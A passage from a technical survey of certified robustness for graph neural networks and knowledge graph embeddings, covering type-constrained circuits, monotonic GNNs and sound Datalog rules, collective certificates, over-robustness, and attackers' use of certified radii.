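To enforce a constraint, the model multiplies a triple's squared score by 1 if the triple is allowed and by 0 if it isn't. For constraints on the types of heads and tails, the total still splits in the same way, but the sums for each relation include only its permitted entities. A disallowed triple such as (Tim Burton, directed, Johnny Depp) then has probability zero whatever the vectors are.

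The guarantee therefore holds under any poisoning of the training triples, as long as the attacker can't change the constraints or the entities' types. It would also stop the symmetry attack from the earlier example, which adds (Johnny Depp, directed, Tim Burton). That triple has probability zero, so the operator would have to discard it before training.

The constraints exclude only some errors. For example, "Johnny Depp directed Edward Scissorhands" satisfies the type constraint but is false. For a single query, an operator could get the same guarantee from any KGE by deleting candidates of the wrong type from the ranking. The circuits add exact probabilities and the ability to generate new triples that obey the constraints. Loconte and colleagues report little or no loss in link prediction.

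### Predictions that added facts cannot remove

Tena Cucala and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable GNN-Based Models over Knowledge Graphs*, restrict a GNN so that its predictions follow logical rules. A simple layer of this type is

$$\mathbf h_v^{(l+1)} = \sigma\Big(A_l\,\mathbf h_v^{(l)} + \sum_{r} B_{l,r}\max_{u\in N_r(v)}\mathbf h_u^{(l)} + \mathbf b_l\Big)$$

where $N_r(v)$ contains v's neighbours through relation r. All entries of A and B are non-negative, and σ never decreases and never outputs a negative number. The model predicts a fact if the final value reaches a fixed threshold.

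Such a GNN is monotonic, meaning that adding facts to the graph never removes a prediction. An added fact can only raise a node's input or give it another neighbour. Neither change lowers a maximum, and with non-negative weights a larger input never produces a smaller output. Each layer therefore passes on values at least as large as before, so a score that met the threshold still meets it.

Every positive prediction is therefore certified to survive any number of added facts, without adding noise or taking a vote. By the same argument, a fact that is not predicted stays unpredicted after any number of deletions. An ordinary GCN lacks these guarantees because its weights can be negative and a new edge reduces the weight of existing messages.

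The attacker can still create false predictions. Suppose the model has learned that whoever directed a film worked on it. Adding (Johnny Depp, directed, Big Fish) then makes it falsely predict that Depp worked on Big Fish. The guarantee doesn't cover rankings, because an added fact can raise a competitor's score. It also holds only for fixed weights. A retrained model is still monotonic but may have learned different rules.

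### Rules that a model provably follows

The rule about directors can be written in Datalog, a logical language for rules of the form "if these facts hold, so does this one":

$$\text{worked\_on}(x,y) \leftarrow \text{directed}(x,y)$$

A rule is sound for a model if the model predicts the rule's conclusion on every graph where the rule's conditions hold. Testing every graph is impossible, but one test is enough for a monotonic model with maximum aggregation. The tester runs the model on a graph containing only the rule's conditions, here a single "directed" fact between two new entities. If the model predicts the conclusion there, it also predicts it on every graph that contains those facts, because additional facts can't remove a prediction.

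*On the Correspondence Between Monotonic Max-Sum GNNs and Datalog* (2023) also covers GNNs that sum their neighbours' messages. Each such model has a set of Datalog rules that produces exactly the same predictions when applied once. Rules with a fixed number of conditions are enough, even though a node can have any number of neighbours, because a sum of non-negative messages passes a threshold after a limited number of them, and the others can't bring it back down.

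Finding all the rules can take too long. In *Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions* (2025), the researchers checked every rule with up to two conditions on most data sets, but had to stop at one condition on an extract of Freebase with many relations.

The same work extends monotonic GNNs to models that score triples the way a KGE does. DistMult suits this because a sum of products of non-negative numbers can't fall when one of them rises. With TransE, raising one coordinate of the head's vector can move h + r away from t, which lowers the score.

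*Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules* (2024) examines R-GCN, an ordinary relational GNN that gives each relation its own weights and allows them to be negative. Each output channel is a number that decides whether the model predicts facts of a certain type. If added facts can lower this number without limit, no rule for that type of fact can be sound, however many conditions the rule has. For example, if the score for a prediction starts 2 above the threshold and each new neighbour of some kind lowers it by 0.5, five added facts remove the prediction.

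"Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules" reports that R-GCNs trained on standard benchmarks were verified to have no sound Datalog rules, although many of the models were highly accurate. An attacker who can add enough facts at test time can therefore overturn any positive prediction of such a model. This may take many facts, so the result doesn't rule out certificates against attackers who can add only a few.

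Training R-GCNs to learn more sound rules lowered their accuracy. Accuracy can fall partly because some useful patterns aren't monotonic. A model might reasonably predict that a person is alive because the graph contains no date of death, but a monotonic model has to keep that prediction even after someone adds the date.

A rule can also be sound for a model without being true. *Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions* reports one monotonic model that found every true fact in the test but was right in only 52% of its positive predictions. The test had equally many true and false facts, so the model was predicting almost all of them to be true. It had 176,836 sound rules with two conditions, while another model with 92% accuracy had 11,995. If a model predicted every possible fact, every rule would be sound for it, and no attacker could remove any of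 its predictions by adding or deleting facts.

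## Why attacks and certificates leave a gap

For a GCN with one hidden layer and ordinary training on CiteSeer, 17% of nodes are certified against an attacker who may change 12 features. An attack with the same budget flips the predictions for about two thirds of the nodes. The other 16% or so are undecided because no proof covers them and no known attack breaks them. On Cora-ML, 54% are certified, about a quarter flip, and about 21% are undecided. *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks* derives the certified and flipped shares from one calculation, so both use the same model, data and attacker.

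The attack only tries feature changes derived from the proof's dual solution. Zügner and Günnemann ran no separate attack because they considered the comparison unnecessary for a method with guarantees. A more thorough attack might change the predictions for some of the undecided nodes. The rest would be robust nodes that the method can't certify because its bound is too loose.

### Comparisons that don't match

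Most published attack results and certificates can't be paired like this. *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?* (2021) tested GNN designs with both attacks and smoothing certificates, which ranked the designs differently. The paper suggests this happened because the attacks often used more edits than the certificates could cover, sometimes changing tens of edges, and because they targeted the base models, whereas the certificates apply to the smoothed ones. It concludes that certificates can't yet replace attack experiments.

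An attack on the base model can therefore succeed within the certified radius without contradicting the proof. Bojchevski and colleagues note that base models tend to be less robust than their smoothed versions.

For voting over separately trained models, almost the whole range is undecided. The attack that Gosch and colleagues tried wasn't designed for voting, so nobody knows how much of this gap comes from the certificate and how much from the weak attack.

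### What relaxation costs

Many certificates save time by relaxing an exact problem, which gives the attacker options that no real attacker has. Where researchers have computed both versions, the relaxed certificate is often only slightly weaker. For flipped labels on CiteSeer, relaxing the exact program lowered certified accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points. In *Collective Robustness Certificates*, the exact and relaxed counts of Cora nodes that survive a single attack differed by at most 4% for deleted features and 4.3% for deleted edges.

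The exact count took up to 94 hours for features and 64 hours for edges, so the comparison stops at budgets of 8 and 12 changes. The gap seemed to grow slightly with the budget, so it could be larger at budgets of several hundred changes, where only the relaxed version is practical.

A triangle graph shows how such a gap arises. Suppose a one-layer GNN sums the neighbours' messages, and each node changes class only if it loses both its edges. An attacker who deletes two of the three edges isolates exactly one node, so two predictions survive. With the same budget, the relaxed attacker can delete two thirds of every edge. Each node then loses 4/3 of its two edges, which the relaxed program counts as two thirds of a changed prediction. This adds up to two changed predictions over the three nodes, so the relaxed certificate guarantees only that one prediction survives.

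Even an exact solution can leave a large gap if the proof uses too little information. For smoothed models, the exact collective count is the best possible given only the vote shares and the part of the graph that can influence each node. A proof that also used the network's weights might certify more.

### One graph for all nodes

Adding up per-node certificates leaves another gap. Suppose ten nodes have disjoint neighbourhoods, and each changes class after two edits in its own neighbourhood. An attacker with a budget of two edits can change any one of them, so none has a certificate. But changing one node takes both edits, so any single attack leaves at least nine predictions unchanged. The attacker would need 20 edits to change all ten.

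*Collective Robustness Certificates* turns this argument into an optimisation problem. It starts from any existing per-node certificate and proceeds as follows:

1. For each node n, find the smallest budget $p_n$ for which the existing method gives no certificate.
2. List the nodes N(n) whose features can influence n. In a two-layer GNN, these are the nodes within two steps.
3. Let the attacker distribute r edits over the graph, with $b_m$ edits at node m.
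4. Count node n as lost only if at least $p_n$ edits fall within N(n).

For changed features, the guaranteed number of surviving predictions among the target nodes T is

$$\min_{b,t}\ |T|-\sum_{n\in T}t_n \quad\text{with}\quad \sum_{m\in N(n)}b_m\ \ge\ p_n t_n,\qquad \sum_m b_m\le r$$

where $t_n$ is 1 if node n is lost and 0 otherwise. The proof is short. Edits outside N(n) don't affect n, so undoing them leaves its prediction the same. If fewer than $p_n$ edits remain, the per-node certificate covers them.

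When the attacker may make several kinds of change, a single number $p_n$ is not enough, so the method stores the smallest uncertified combinations, such as three deleted features with one deleted edge. A node counts as lost only if the edits in its neighbourhood match or exceed one of these combinations for every kind of change.

For smoothed GCNs, the relaxed version produced these results:

| Graph | Change | Average radius, per-node count | Average radius, collective count |
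|---|---|---|---|
| CiteSeer | Deleted features | 7.18 | 351.73 |
| Reuters | Deleted features | 6.54 | 265.62 |
| WebKB | Deleted features | 8.08 | 309.32 |

Reuters and WebKB are graphs built from text collections. With Zügner and Günnemann's dual-based GCN proof instead of smoothing, and at most 21 added features per node, the average on CiteSeer rose from 17.12 to 971.36. Each calculation on CiteSeer took less than half a second once the per-node certificates were available.

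The paper computes these averages over budgets, weighting each budget by the share of nodes still certified there. In the example with ten nodes, the average is 0.5 for the per-node count and 6.5 for the collective one. With 100 such nodes, the collective average would be 66.5, although each node would be as fragile as before, because a larger graph takes more edits to damage throughout. These averages therefore don't mean that a typical node withstands 351 deletions.

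Per-node certificates gave the highest certified ratios on Cora-ML, while collective certificates gave the highest on PubMed. The paper attributes this difference to graph structure, but graph size may also explain it. PubMed has seven times as many nodes, so a fixed number of edits can reach a smaller share of them.

The collective count suits an operator who cares about overall damage, such as the loss in a fraud detector's accuracy across a whole network. It doesn't identify which predictions will stay the same under attack. In the example, any one attack leaves nine of the ten predictions unchanged, but the attacker chooses which one changes, so a person whose account is at stake still needs a per-node certificate.

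Combining separate limits on the attacker makes the guarantee more realistic. On Cora-ML, allowing at most one deleted edge per node more than doubled the certified ratio at a global budget of 1,000 deletions. The method can also limit how many nodes the attacker controls, even if the original per-node certificate has no such option. Once the global budget covers every change permitted at those nodes, increasing it further does not lower the certified ratio.

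The certificates are consistent with the attack experiments for one defence, RGCN, which is among the seven that Mujkanovic and colleagues found less robust than claimed. At 21 deleted features on Cora-ML, RGCN had a collective certified ratio of 74%, compared with 76.9% for an undefended GCN and 88.3% for soft medoid aggregation, which limits the influence of outlying neighbours.

### Where the neighbourhood argument fails

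The gain disappears if the attacker can add edges anywhere. A new edge can bring any node into the target's neighbourhood, so N(n) has to include the whole graph. Every edit can then affect every node, so the collective count is no better than adding up the per-node certificates. *Collective Robustness Certificates* describes edge additions as less relevant in practice. That may not hold on a social network, where a fraudster can add connections by following other users.

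Injected nodes cause the same problem, but a limit on their edges can solve it. Suppose a one-layer GNN changes a node's class only if two fake accounts both connect to it, and each fake account may have three edges. Both accounts can connect to any given node, so none of the ten nodes in the example has a per-node certificate. But they can both connect to at most three nodes, so at least seven predictions cannot change. *Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks* extends collective certificates to attackers who inject nodes, using smoothing to limit the influence of each injected node.

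Another difficulty is a model in which every prediction depends on the whole input, even if distant parts matter little. In 2023, Schuchardt and colleagues proposed localized smoothing for such models. It adds little noise near the target and more noise farther away. Heavy noise on distant parts costs little accuracy and makes changes there easier to certify. For Gaussian noise with a spread of σ nearby and 4σ farther away, rescaling the usual formula gives the condition

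$$\sqrt{\left(\frac{\lVert\delta_{\text{near}}\rVert}{\sigma}\right)^2+\left(\frac{\lVert\delta_{\text{far}}\rVert}{4\sigma}\right)^2} < \Phi^{-1}(\underline p)$$

A distant shift therefore counts a quarter as much as a nearby one. A collective calculation can use such weights in place of strict neighbourhoods. In the ten-node example, suppose an edit in a node's own neighbourhood counts as 1, an edit elsewhere counts as 0.1, and a node is lost once its total reaches 2. With a budget of two edits, nine predictions are still safe. But 11 edits, with at least one in each neighbourhood, are enough to lose all ten, whereas it takes 20 if distant edits have no effect. The noise also differs from target to target, so the nodes can no longer all share one batch of noisy copies.

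A KGE has no fixed neighbourhoods, because retraining can move every vector. Collective counting can still help against poisoning, as the exact label certificates showed, and voting over separate parts of the triples could take the place of neighbourhoods. For example, three models could each train on a different third of the graph and vote on three queries. If each winning answer gets two votes, from a different pair of models each time, an attacker who edits one triple can corrupt any one model, so no answer can be certified on its own. But each model votes for only two of the winning answers, so whichever model the attacker corrupts, the remaining answer keeps both its votes and is guaranteed to survive.

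### When the answer ought to change

A certificate treats every changed prediction as a failure. This makes sense only if the attacker's edits don't change the correct answer. Researchers usually assume this without checking, and on real graphs checking is hard. For example, nobody knows the correct class of a paper in a citation graph after an attacker has replaced half its citations.

*Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, by Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), uses synthetic graphs to avoid this problem. A random process gives each node a class and then draws its features and edges with probabilities that depend on the classes. Since the researchers know these probabilities, they can calculate a node's most likely class before and after any edit. They call a model over-robust if it keeps its original prediction after the edits have made a different class more likely. All the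 GNNs they assessed were over-robust.

Suppose a node's features make class A eight times as likely as class B, and links within a class are four times as likely as links between classes. The node has three neighbours, all known to belong to A. Ignoring the slight evidence from missing edges, the odds for A are

$$8\times 4^3 = 512 \text{ to } 1$$

Each new link to a node of class B divides these odds by four. After four such links, the odds are still 2 to 1 in favour of A, but after five they are 2 to 1 in favour of B. A certificate for up to eight added edges would prove that the model still predicts A after five to eight such links, even though B is then more likely.

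Whether this is a fault depends on what the class means. If the classes are communities, a person who gains enough friends in another group may really have moved to it. Jia and colleagues raised the same concern about their certificates for community detection. A fraudster, however, is still a fraudster after connecting to 50 honest users. The synthetic calculation treats these new links as honest evidence, although the fraudster added them to mislead. A fraud detector should keep its answer even when the calculation on the altered graph favours another class.

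A larger certified radius is an improvement only if the correct answer stays the same for every change within that radius. If the radius for deleted edges is at least the number of edges a node has, the prediction provably stays the same even when all of them are deleted. The node's features may justify that prediction, but then a model that ignores edges might perform just as well.

The same check is possible for knowledge graphs. An average entity in FB15k-237 appears in 37 triples. If 50 separately trained models all give the same answer, a certificate could guarantee that it stays in the top ten after up to 45 edits. The attacker could then delete every triple about an average entity and still have eight edits left. An answer that survives this can't depend on anything the graph records about the entity. It might be a very common answer to that kind of question, such as "English" for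 the language of a film.

Over-robustness also changes how to read attack results. If an attack edits a graph enough to change the correct answer, some of the changed predictions that researchers count as broken could be correct for the edited graph.

### Certified radii as a guide for attackers

Certificates can also help attackers. Wang, Pang and Dong (2023), in *Turning Strengths into Weaknesses*, used certified radii to estimate which nodes' predictions are easiest to flip and directed existing attacks towards those nodes. On Cora, with a budget of 20% of the edges, this made two test-time attacks 5.6% and 7.0% more effective in relative terms. Two poisoning attacks improved by 10.3% and 12.2%.

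A small radius doesn't prove that a node is weak, since the bound may be loose. But the attacker needs only a rough ranking of the nodes. Wang and colleagues estimated the radii at 90% confidence, using 200 noisy copies for test-time attacks and only 20 retrained models for poisoning. Directing the attacks by node degree or centrality also helped, but less than using the radii.

Retraining the GNN on attacked graphs gave limited protection. It raised accuracy under one of the test-time attacks from 73% to 76%, but lowered accuracy on the clean graph from 84% to 73%. The retrained model was more accurate on the attacked graph than on the clean one, so it had probably adapted to that particular attack.

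Keeping the radii secret would not stop an attacker who can run the model on noisy graphs, because they can estimate the radii themselves. It might hinder an attacker who lacks that access. An operator who wants to publish evidence of robustness could release the collective count, which doesn't reveal which nodes are weakest.
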